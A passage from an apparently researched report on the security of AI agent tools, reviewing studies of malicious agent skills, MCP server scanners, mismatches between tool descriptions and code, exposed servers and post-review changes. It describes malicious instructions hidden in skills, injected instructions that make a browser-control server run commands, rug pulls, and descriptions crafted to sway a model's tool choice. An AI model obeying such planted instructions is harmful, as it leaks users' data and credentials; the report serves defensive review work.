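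Each scan with AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, and Zhao and colleagues describe the results as unstable. Newer models may well do better on the misleading text. The test contained no harmless servers, so it cannot measure either scanner's false-alarm rate. The malicious servers share parts, so the 120 results are not fully independent.

### Agent skills: code and instructions in one package

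Researchers have done larger tests on agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task matches their description. Both the scripts and the instructions can do harm, but ordinary malware scanners check only the scripts, and prompt injection scanners check only the instructions.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, keeping only those whose harmful behaviour they had observed in a sandbox, and collected another 703 from public registries and sharing sites. The best skill scanner reached an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 88.6%. The skill scanner that was best at detecting malicious code caught 98.4% of it but did far worse on malicious instructions. Tools borrowed from other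 fields often flagged harmless skills as malicious, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000.

The choice of test set can reverse a scanner's ranking. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, ranked near the bottom on the full set but at the top on the skills from public sources, and its detection rate differed by 66 percentage points between the two. Most of those public skills belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency, and 81% came from two accounts, so a scanner could score very well on them by recognising that one campaign.

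Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined several collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills and trained text classifiers on part of it. When the skills were split at random, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.932 out of 1, averaged over both groups. On collections it had not seen in training, its score fell to 0.665. It detected 95.6% of the malicious skills in those collections but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Ready-made scanners with few false alarms detected only a small fraction of the malicious skills. The labels were not always reliable, since different collections had marked 34 identical skills as both malicious and harmless, and Wang and colleagues excluded these.

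Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of individual products in a smaller test, reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They chose warning thresholds using 560 skills, then applied them unchanged to another 140.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, patterns | 26 | 17 |
| YARA, patterns | 73 | 49 |
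| Cisco Skill Scanner, patterns and data flow | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | 68 | 5 |

YARA raised an average of 106 warnings on a harmless skill and 60 on a malicious one, so counting warnings did not help much in identifying malicious skills. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner made both false positives and false negatives more frequent, at least with the small model used here.

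The last system in the table is not a static scanner, because it combines patterns and much larger language models with a record of what each skill did in a sandbox. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave it only each skill's own text, it detected 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 harmless ones. With the sandbox record added, it detected 63 malicious skills and flagged 5 harmless ones. They ran each skill once, for at most five minutes, and had not independently checked all the skills they counted as harmless.

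Detection rates are likely to be lower against authors who know which scanner they face and design their tools to pass it.

### When reviewers cannot settle the answer

All these error rates depend on knowing which skills are malicious. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) had to determine this for skills already on sale or free to install in three marketplaces. Their scanner uses a small language model to pick out the five passages of each skill that draw most of its attention (the internal weight it gives to each part of the text). A larger model then judges only those passages. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost about $34. For comparison, they also had the larger model read skills in full.

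Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools that might have a legitimate use, and 27 as false alarms. They could not agree on the remaining 121. The published precision of 83% is 131 out of 158, which leaves out both the disputed skills and the security tools. If the security tools count as not malicious, precision over all 359 skills would be 36% if every disputed skill were harmless and 70% if every one were malicious. The reviewers had security experience and read each skill in full, yet they disagreed on a third of the cases, so there is no accepted answer for checking a scanner's verdict on those skills.

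Judging whether a skill is safe often requires a fact that isn't in its file. For example, a skill that uploads configuration files to "team storage" is useful if the team owns the storage and theft if a stranger does, and reading the instructions more closely won't show who owns it.

The new scanner found 109 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, but that list excludes any malicious skills that both the scanner and the full reading missed. In the laboratory, where Etteib and colleagues had planted the malicious instructions themselves, the scanner found 11 of 21 with the same five-passage setting and raised no false alarms.

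In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner made by their employer, the security company Snyk, that combines language models with fixed rules. For the most serious kinds of problem, it detected 90% to 100% of 76 confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular ones. But the scanner had already flagged the 76 skills before anyone confirmed them as malicious, so it would be expected to detect most of them again. The researchers warn that the result holds only for their curated test set.

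Two studies of Cisco Skill Scanner disagree even more sharply. Truong-Le and colleagues, who counted a single warning as a positive verdict, found that it detected 73 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Etteib and colleagues found that it detected 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of the 13 harmless ones. The studies tested different skills and may have used different settings, so a report that the scanner found nothing can mean quite different things.

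Scanners also often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on the 61,990 listings covered by all three in the registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Their verdicts conflicted on 23,702 listings, or 38%. Most warnings were also vague. The scanner based on a language model labeled 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious. Requiring each listing to pass all three scanners would catch more problems but also produce more false alarms.

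### What a pass means when few tools are malicious

How safe a passed tool is depends on how common malicious tools are, as well as on the scanner's detection and false-alarm rates. For example, a hypothetical catalogue could contain 10,000 tools, 2% of them malicious, and be checked by a scanner that detects 80% of the malicious tools and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest.

Of the 200 malicious tools, the scanner flags 160 and passes 40. Of the 9,800 harmless ones, it flags 490 and passes 9,310. Only 160 of its 650 warnings are correct, a precision of about 25%. Of the 9,350 tools it passes, 40 are malicious, or about 0.43%, compared with 2% of all tools before the scan.

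A company rarely installs only one tool. If it installs 50 tools that passed the scan, and each tool's chance of being malicious is independent of the others, the probability that all 50 are harmless is 0.9957^50, or about 81%. The chance of at least one malicious tool is therefore about 19%, compared with 64% without the scan.

The next table keeps the invented 2% and substitutes error rates from the tests on skills.

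| Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | Malicious among passed | At least one in 50 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 25% | 0.43% | 19% |
| Cisco, tested by Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | 3% | 0.40% | 18% |
| Cisco, tested by Etteib and colleagues | 15% | 0% | 100% | 1.7% | 58% |
| Text classifier of Wang and colleagues on unseen collections | 96% | 62% | 3% | 0.24% | 11% |

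The text classifier passes the safest set of tools, but it does so by rejecting most of the harmless ones. Nearly all of its warnings are wrong, and a company that overrides them for that reason loses the benefit. Cisco's scanner, in the third row, raised no false alarms on the few harmless skills in that test, but passing it barely lowers the probability that a skill is harmful from the original 2%.

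The true share of malicious tools is uncertain and varies between catalogues. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills among the 3,984 they analysed (1.9%), while Etteib and colleagues confirmed 131, or 0.1% of theirs. Both counts include only tools that a scanner flagged and a person confirmed, so the real shares may be higher. If 0.1% of tools were malicious, fewer than 2% of the warnings from the scanner in the invented example would be correct, and about 0.02% of the tools it passed would be malicious.

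The weakest assumption in the calculation is that tools are independent of one another. Malicious tools tend to arrive in batches from the same author, and two accounts were behind most of Guo and colleagues' public samples. A scanner that misses one copy will probably miss the rest. For a given average number of malicious tools, this clustering makes a set of 50 less likely to contain any, but a set that contains one is more likely to contain several.

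## How well tool documentation matches what the tools do

Scanners search for dangerous code and instructions, so a tool can pass an accurate scanner and still do something other than what its documentation describes. In the office assistant's case, the reviewer of the mail vendor's server and the model that chooses among the tools both work from descriptions instead of code. An error in a description can therefore mislead the reviewer, and then the model each time it handles a request.

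Often nobody checks the model's choice before the tool runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 62.8% of the applications examined ran an enabled tool on the model's request alone. When a host does ask for approval, the employee has little information beyond the same name and description that the model had.

### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, separate a tool's functions, meaning the work it does for the caller, from its effects, meaning what it changes, consumes or sends out along the way. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if at least one of these conditions holds:

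- F(claimed) ≠ F(actual): the functions in the description differ from those in the code.
- E(actual) ⊄ E(declared): the code has an effect that the description leaves out.

A tool is inconsistent if its description lists a function it lacks, but not if the description warns of an effect that never occurs. A vendor could therefore satisfy the second condition by listing every conceivable effect, but readers would learn little from the list.

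Shi and colleagues illustrate seven subtypes with variations on a file-search tool.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
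| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | First gives every user full access to the search folder |
| Undeclared data flow | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

The subtypes overlap, since a tool that secretly searches cloud storage also has to send the search term there.

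### Checking descriptions against code

To find such cases in bulk, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which reads a tool's code without running it. DCIChecker uses ordinary program analysis to find the function that runs when the model calls the tool, follow calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and list sensitive operations such as network requests. It then has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the collected code with the tool's description.

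When asked whether a tool's description and code are consistent, the model tends to accept them unless the mismatch is obvious, but when asked whether they are inconsistent, it finds faults that aren't there. DCIChecker asks both questions and accepts the result if the answers agree, including on the subtype. If they differ, it gives the model both lines of reasoning in a third prompt and has it decide.

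Two researchers labeled 400 real pairs of description and code by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. The three arrangements performed as follows against those labels.

| Method | Precision | Inconsistent pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse question only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both questions, then arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The two answers differed on 153 of the 400 pairs, so the arbitration step did a good deal of the work.

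The 97.5% overstates the share of inconsistencies that the checker would find in a whole catalogue. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 pairs that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 false alarms in the first group and 5 missed inconsistencies in the second. In their full collection, however, the checker passed 15,123 pairs and flagged only 1,907. If the sample's error rates hold there (4% of flagged pairs and 2.5% of passed pairs), the checker missed about 380 inconsistencies and correctly flagged about 1,830, or about 83% of the total. Because the sample contains only five misses, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 68% to 92%.

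Security scanners are a poor substitute for this kind of check. Shi and colleagues also made 280 pairs with deliberate inconsistencies. DCIChecker flagged 263 of them, compared with 69 for Snyk's Agent Scan and 58 for Bandit, which looks for common security faults in Python code. DCIChecker did worst on vague descriptions, where it caught 26 of 40. It also works only on Python servers, and the bundle it assembles omits code from other packages the tool uses. If one of those packages sends undisclosed usage reports to its maker, DCIChecker may miss them.

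### How common inconsistencies are

Shi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,214 Python servers from several public marketplaces. It flagged 1,907 of the servers' 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 tools had no description for the checker to compare. Excluding those, it flagged 11.2%. About 21% of all the tools had either no description or one that the checker judged inconsistent. Developers may leave descriptions out without noticing, because the Python software for building MCP servers can take the description from a comment inside the function. If the developer wrote no such comment, the model gets no description.

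At least one tool was inconsistent with its documentation on 775 servers, or 35%. The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60% of all cases. Tools on the same server tended to have the same kind of fault, probably because one developer had written them all from the same template. A reviewer who finds one mismatch therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools for the same fault.

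### Harmless omissions and undeclared data flows

The 9.93% includes mismatches that are not dangerous. About three quarters of the cases concerned functions, and the most common subtype, at 35.4%, was descriptions that overstated what the code did. In one example, a tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. The user gets a useless answer, but the tool does not leak confidential data.

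Undeclared effects made up the other 24.8%, and some of these are also minor. One tool's description covers sending a document to an outside service and returning the text, but omits the intermediate file that the tool leaves on the disk. That file matters mainly if the document is confidential and other people can read the disk.

Another tool is described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but it uploads the PDF to an external service. If the office assistant used it on the March invoice, the invoice would leave the company, and neither the employee nor the model would have reason to expect that. The missing detail would take no more words to state than the one about the intermediate file, so a reviewer has to judge mismatches by where the data goes rather than by how much of the wording is wrong.

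The 24.8% figure does not show how many undeclared data flows there are. Shi and colleagues classified the PDF tool as both overclaimed function and data leakage, but their totals count each case only once, under its main subtype. Some undeclared data flows may therefore be counted as functional faults. The 24.8% also includes tools that merely use a lot of disk space.

A tool's description can also list a safeguard that the tool doesn't have. One tool for placing orders on an exchange is described as asking the user for explicit approval first, but its code submits the order immediately. A company that relied on this description and switched off its host's own confirmation would have no approval step left. Another tool is described as a simple echo, but it adds a secret key from the server's settings to every reply. The key then enters the model's input, and the model in a system like the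 office assistant could send it in an email.

Shi and colleagues do not accuse the developers of bad intent. Many mismatches probably come from plans that nobody carried out or from code that changed after someone wrote the description. The motive makes little difference to the company whose invoice has been uploaded.

### How descriptions affect the model's choice of tool

A description can be accurate but so vague that the model picks another tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of defects in 10,831 MCP servers collected by March 2025. The most common defect, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name that other tools also used. The paper also reports 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns, and 773 in which it omitted side effects. A small language model, gpt-4o-mini,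 identified the kinds of defect by comparing descriptions with code, so the counts are rougher than those from a hand-checked sample would be.

A follow-up experiment tested whether defects in tool descriptions change which tools a model chooses. For ten types of server, the researchers wrote descriptions that were good or poor in one respect and left the code unchanged. They gave each tool a random identifier so that its name could not influence the choice, and ran 1,000 requests with gpt-4o-mini. The model chose a tool 17.8% of the time when its description made clear what the tool was for and when to use it, and 6.2% of the time when it did not. The rates were 15.9% for descriptions with good accuracy and 7.1% for those with poor accuracy. Completeness had a smaller effect, and brevity had hardly any.

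In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group. The model chose that server 72% of the time. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, which is a weak baseline because a model does not choose at random among the original descriptions either. A better baseline would have been how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite. Still, in every group the model chose the server with the rewritten description for between 65% and 81% of requests, and that server's advantage was largest when the request was short and vague.

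The model never saw the code, so it could not have favored accurate descriptions because they were true. It must have responded to features that accurate descriptions tend to have, such as precise accounts of each parameter. It would probably respond the same way to a false description with those features. Wang and colleagues did not test deliberately false descriptions, and they used a single small model, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models.

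A tool's description affects how the model uses the company's other tools. Suppose the mail vendor adds its own document search, with a clearer description than the package on the laptops has. The model may start sending searches to the vendor's machines, although the reviewed package still works as before. A reviewer who reads each description separately would miss this, and would have to run typical requests with all the tools connected to find it.

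### What live servers reveal about access control

A reviewer cannot answer some questions from source code and documentation alone because the answers depend on how the server is set up. For example, the code may contain a sign-in check that one setting can turn off. It may also fetch any web address it receives, which is more dangerous on a machine that can reach a company's internal systems than on an isolated one.

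In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) used four searches in July 2026 to find 640 live servers on the public internet, and actively tested 414 of them. Of those 414, 380 did not use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant limited access to their accounts. The MCP specification makes OAuth optional, and some of the 380 used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all of them were open to everyone. In one of the searches, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use their tools without any credential.

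Even these figures may overstate how exposed MCP servers are in general. Padilla did not actively test servers that rejected every probe, and according to the ethics statement, all the tested servers were reachable without authentication. A sample chosen this way will contain few well-protected servers.

The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports, and Padilla checked each one by hand. One concerned a document server with a tool that fetched any web address the caller supplied. Padilla gave the tool the internal address from which programs on Amazon's cloud can obtain credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere, which suggests that the server tried to connect. Padilla did not retrieve the contents, so the delay does not establish that an attacker could have obtained credentials. A reviewer could find the missing address check in the source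 code, but could not tell from the code which addresses the machine running it can reach.

Source code analysis alone could have revealed at least one of the problems that Padilla argues it would have missed. A search tool passed the caller's text unfiltered into a database query, a flaw that data-flow analysers are designed to find. The live test also showed that the flaw worked on a server people could reach.

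Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and input formats and sent at most harmless test commands, so the count depends on the documentation being accurate.

The study has other limits. It covers only servers reachable over the web, which excludes anything like the document-search package on the laptops. One person did all the checking, and Padilla had not yet measured how often the automatic tests give wrong results. The 640 servers are a small part of the more than 21,000 that an internet-wide search had found in May. Of the 464 servers found in one search, 193 were missing from the next search three days later.

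The company can use the test account to run similar checks on the mail server, such as whether it rejects an expired token or a request for someone else's mailbox. The company cannot see what the vendor's machine does with the messages.

### Declared and observed network traffic

For a package that runs locally, the company can watch outgoing connections itself. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-SandboxScan* with popular MCP projects from GitHub. They classified each project's tools by their declared capabilities, called some of the tools, and recorded signs of network activity, including connections that the test environment blocked. The comparison below covers the 33 projects that completed the deeper of the two tests.

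| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation suggests network use | 5 | 14 |
| Documentation does not suggest it | 4 | 10 |

A reviewer would want to know about the four projects in the lower left. In one, a desktop configuration tool tried to connect to an outside host that provides browser support, although nothing in its description indicated network use. The connection may well have been innocent. The classifier may have misclassified some of the other three, so four is not a firm count of misleading descriptions.

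The results for the 14 projects in the upper right do not show that their documentation is wrong. Tan and colleagues skipped tools that looked likely to change or delete anything, and they called the rest with simple made-up arguments. A tool that contacts an outside service only after a successful sign-in would not have done so in these tests. The tests also do not rule out activity in the ten projects where none was declared or observed.

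The researchers also planted recognisable marker values in settings, files and arguments, and checked whether the tools returned them. Tools in 12 of the 33 projects did. These cases include both possible leaks and ordinary behaviour. One tool returned a value from the server's environment settings, where developers often keep passwords and keys. In another case, an error message merely repeated the invalid argument the test had supplied.

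Only 35 of the 91 projects that Tan and colleagues tried to run completed even the first, simpler test. Of the rest, 19 could not be built, 31 failed to start properly, and 6 failed or timed out during the calls. A company reviewing only the document-search package could supply a working account, the right settings and realistic documents. It could then run much more of the package's code than an automatic study could, though not necessarily all of it.

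## How tools change after they have been reviewed

A reviewer's findings about the document-search package and the mail server stay true for different lengths of time, depending on which part of the tool changes. Four things can change besides the model.

| What can change | Example in the office assistant | Where the change is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Registry text | The mail server's entry lists a new address | The registry's version history |
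| Tool descriptions sent to the model | The mail-sending tool gains a new setting | The list of tools that the server sends to the host |
| Code and its dependencies | The search package installs a newer PDF library | Files on the laptop; for the mail server, only on the vendor's machines |
| Remote behaviour | The mail server returns different results or keeps copies | The server's responses, if anywhere |

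Each part of a tool can change without the others. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a publisher releases a harmless tool and later makes it harmful, as happened with the mail package postmark-mcp. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

### Changes in registry entries

The official MCP Registry keeps every published version of an entry, so changes in registry text are the easiest to count. Kraishan's census compared the description, listed packages and remote addresses across successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. At least one of these changed on 4,547 servers (51.1%).

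Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the wording or the destination changed. Most of these servers had a rewritten description, which can be as minor as a corrected spelling mistake. Each change came with a new version number, so the changes were not hidden.

The percentages leave out servers with only one version. With those included, about 21% of the 21,643 servers in the registry had changed something, and 17% had changed something silently.

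The most serious silent change is a move to another host. Kraishan found that 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. The share among remote servers must be higher, because only 36% of the version records list a remote address. If the mail vendor's entry changed like this, a client that looked up the same name again would send the employees' mail to a machine that nobody had reviewed. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

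Kraishan also reports that the median time to a server's first change was zero days, and concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. This conclusion is too strong, because Kraishan appears to measure from when the publisher first lists the server, and many developers correct a new entry within hours. A company that reviews the server three months later reviews the corrected version.

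The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 version records contains one. The 51.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the descriptions that models read have changed.

### How many entries change in a month

A company needs to know how many of the entries it has reviewed will change within a given time. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured this with 120 copies of the same registry, made over 89 days between April and July 2026. Bharti computed one content hash for each whole entry and another for its description, which is a text of at most 100 characters about the server, not the longer descriptions of individual tools.

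Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and the description changed in 3.3%. After 89 days the figures were about 19% and 7%, but these depend on a small number of early entries.

These rates are compatible with Kraishan's much higher ones, because Kraishan covered up to eleven months and calculated the rates only among servers with several versions. Of all servers in that census, 15% had rewritten their description. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) gives the corresponding figure for Bharti's 89 days as 8.6%.

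It is tempting to calculate a monthly rate from a daily one. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every entry had that chance of changing each day, regardless of what it had done before, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 35.8%.

This estimate is three times the measured 11.9% because the same servers change repeatedly. In a registry of 1,000 entries where 15 change every day, about 36% would change within a month if each day's 15 were drawn at random, but only 1.5% would change if they were always the same 15. The real registry falls between these two cases. Bharti counted 15,805 changes on 4,652 servers, while three quarters of the servers followed for long enough never changed. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

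The same formula is more appropriate for a set of different entries. If a company has reviewed 20 randomly chosen entries, and each has a 3.32% chance of a changed description within 30 days, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0332)^20 ≈ 49%.

Bharti's 30-day rate of change for descriptions ranged from 2.6% to 4.2%, depending on the starting date. At those rates, the chance that at least one of the 20 descriptions changes would be 41% to 57%. The chance that at least one of the 20 entries changes in any way is about 92%.

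These figures are based on the assumption that entries change independently. Like malicious tools from the same author, changes may come in batches, because one publisher may update all its servers in the same week. In one group that Bharti followed from its first appearance, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth, so a company that installs newly listed servers should expect more changes than the average suggests.

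### Changes in tool descriptions

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers for *MCPEvol-Bench*. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and removed another 22.1%, leaving fewer than half unchanged. These percentages are not monthly rates, because the servers averaged 18 versions each and had existed for different lengths of time. In packages published on npm, the most common changes were new tools and edited tool descriptions.

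Liu and colleagues also tested remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. When a server stops working, the company may have to replace it quickly with one that nobody has reviewed.

Even a helpful edit to a tool's description can change what a model does. In one example, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it searched for all trains between the two cities. The edited description added that the agent could look up station codes with another tool. The agent did so, searched only between two particular stations, and missed the other trains.

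To measure how changes to tools affect agents, Liu and colleagues had one language model make realistic changes to 123 servers and another score agents' work from 1 to 10. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7.15 to 6.77. They report that a test using real version histories confirms the problem, but agents in that test scored lower on the old versions than on the current ones, probably because the tasks were written for the current versions. Updates therefore do not necessarily make tools worse for agents, but testing a model with one version of a tool provides only weak evidence about how it will perform with another.

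### New dependencies under a fixed version number

Even if the company installs one exact release of the document-search package and never updates it, the other packages it depends on may still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes how James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, examined an administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab. The workstation's configuration named one fixed release of an MCP server throughout, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

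The cause was uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The project had a lock file listing an exact version for every dependency, but uvx did not use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose versions again from the public Python Package Index, following the package's looser requirements.

Most starts reused a stored copy, so there were far fewer sets (15) than starts. But each rebuild could have picked up a hijacked release, which may be available for only minutes or hours. The servers on this workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and any code in their dependencies would have had the same access. The report does not suggest that any of the 15 sets was malicious.

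One workstation cannot show how common the problem is. Corelight also looked at 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found that 23 of them, if installed as recommended, would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. This is a better indication, although the 35 servers were not a random sample.

### Changed behaviour under a fixed version number

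In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same call to a tool still gets the same answer, which none of the studies above did. They fixed the versions of 16 published MCP servers, called 59 of their tools with a set of inputs and saved the responses. They repeated the same calls eleven times over the next eleven weeks. To allow for ordinary variation, they counted a tool as changed only if its responses differed by more than they had between repeated calls at the start.

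Seven of the 59 tools changed although the version numbers stayed the same:

- Three weather tools returned new weather data, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted steadily. On a scale from 0 (identical responses) to 1 (entirely different), its distance from the saved responses rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days. Two other tools on the same server did not change at all.
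- Three tools gave differently worded error messages after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers' software kit accepts two major versions of the library that writes these messages, so the reinstallation could choose a different one.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these cases. The error messages are an example of the dependency problem that Corelight found. The drift in the recommendations probably came from the remote service behind the tool, so saving a copy of the server's code could not have prevented it.

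Seven in 59 is a rough figure for a small set of read-only tools that need no account. It may be too low because ten of the tools returned an error for every test call, and the researchers could only check that the error stayed the same.

### Content hashes

Comparing content hashes is the simplest way to notice that a description has changed. For the office assistant it would work as follows:

1. During the review, the host fetches each tool's full definition: its name, description, input format and annotations.
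2. It converts the definition to a standard layout, so that identical content always produces identical text.
3. It computes the hash of that text and stores it with the review.
4. Whenever a server sends its definitions again, the host repeats the calculation.
5. If the hashes match, the host passes the definition to the model. If they differ, or if the tool is new, the host withholds it until a person has read the change.

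mcpseal is a program that runs between the host and its servers. According to its maker, it makes this comparison every time a server sends a definition. When it blocks a definition, it shows the old and new descriptions.

The standard layout in the second step helps prevent false alarms. When Bharti first looked for outdated verdicts in a scanner's records, 34 of the 781 apparent cases were false because the two hash calculations had treated spaces differently.

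A hash of a tool's definition provides no protection when only the code changes. Chen and colleagues tested this with sets of five tools, one genuine and four that copied its definition but behaved differently. Choosing by hash found the genuine tool 20% of the time, no better than guessing. A hash also cannot distinguish a corrected typo from an injected instruction, so someone has to read every change. If the reviewer missed a harmful instruction, the hash will keep matching while that instruction remains.

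Hosts can store other facts in the same way. Kraishan recommends recording the address's host name and the package's hash on first use and warning the user if either changes. This would have revealed the 370 moves to other hosts.

### Full lock files

A package usually specifies a range of acceptable versions for each dependency, and the installer picks one. A full lock file records the version chosen for every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, and a hash of each file. An installer that enforces the lock file rejects any file whose hash doesn't match.

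Corelight used this method to freeze five servers:

1. It selected one commit of each server's source code.
2. It installed the server once, using a lock file with hashes.
3. It started the installed copy directly, without a launcher that might choose new versions.
4. It turned off update checks.

Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and each time the list of installed packages matched the original. Step 2 is essential because Corelight's server drifted even though it was also tied to a fixed version. Tying each build to one commit, as Docker does, is not enough either, because a commit identifies only the project's own source. A finished build's dependencies stay the same, but the next build may use different ones unless it also follows a lock file.

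Lock files do not cover remote servers, services that a local tool contacts, code that a tool downloads while it runs, or the computer's settings. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a file-access server began to list a second folder that it was allowed to open, although its code and launch settings had not changed. This happened because someone had renamed a folder on the test machine and left a link at the old location. The researchers excluded this case from their seven, but a company would want to know about it.

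### Periodic re-review

Some changes do not appear in a tool's definition or in a local file, so the company has to test the tools again. A reviewer can, on a fixed schedule, compare the current definitions, addresses and installed packages with the stored hashes, repeat a saved set of calls on a test account, and check the frozen packages for newly published vulnerabilities. The reviewer then either renews the approval with a new date or withdraws it.

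Re-scanning is a modest amount of work for a company with three tools, but a directory has to budget for it. Bharti estimates that re-scanning all of the roughly 19,000 registry entries would take about 2,700 scans a day if done weekly, or about 630 a day if done monthly. Re-scanning an entry only when the hash of its description changes would take about 39 scans a day.

A directory that saved work by checking only the servers that had changed most often would probably miss most of the servers whose descriptions change next. Bharti tested this approach by ranking servers on their changes in one period and checking the top 5% in the next. That 5% included only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions then changed. About half of all the servers whose descriptions changed had joined the registry after the ranking, so the ranking could not have included them. Bharti therefore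 recommends checking an entry whenever its hash changes and the whole catalogue at regular intervals.

Reviewers must also check that they are examining the current version. Of the 18,543 verdicts from Bharti's own scanner, 747 referred to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of these verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had used an old copy of the registry.

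A reviewer can call a tool repeatedly and still miss a change in its behaviour. If the tool now gives a wrong answer for a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that m randomly chosen calls include at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − φ)^m. For a tool that is wrong on one input in twenty, the reviewer has about a 50% chance of noticing after 14 calls and about a 95% chance after 59. The formula does not apply if the reviewer's inputs cannot trigger the fault.

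Chen and colleagues secretly replaced four servers with altered copies and gave an agent 16 tasks. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without checks, and in 9 with checks of up to 512 calls per tool. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools performed a calculation on a stored table of numbers, but the test calls named tables that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error.

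Comparing a tool's responses cannot detect harm that leaves them unchanged, such as secretly copying mail. A scheduled check can also miss a change that someone makes and reverses between two reviews, such as a hijacked release that stays online for an afternoon.

### The cost of freezing code

Freezing a tool at its reviewed version prevents unreviewed changes, including security fixes. In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects local-only hosts to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. The maintainer quickly fixed it in version 0.1.16, according to SD Times' *JFrog finds MCP-related vulnerability*. A company that had frozen an earlier release would have kept the flaw, and its hash checks would still have passed.

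Frozen packages go out of date quickly. When Corelight froze one community server from its lock file, 40 of the packages, including some relevant to security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have installed that day.

Some tools stop changing while they still have flaws. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that the research group Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in reference servers that their maintainers had archived. In the worst case, an injected instruction can make a browser-control server run any command on the machine. The maintainers replied that they would not fix it. Since July 2025, npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted, including repeated downloads by the same users. The flaws are also missing from the public list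 of known vulnerabilities, so a tool that checks installed packages against that list would not report them. A company that treated the absence of change as a sign of safety would keep these servers.

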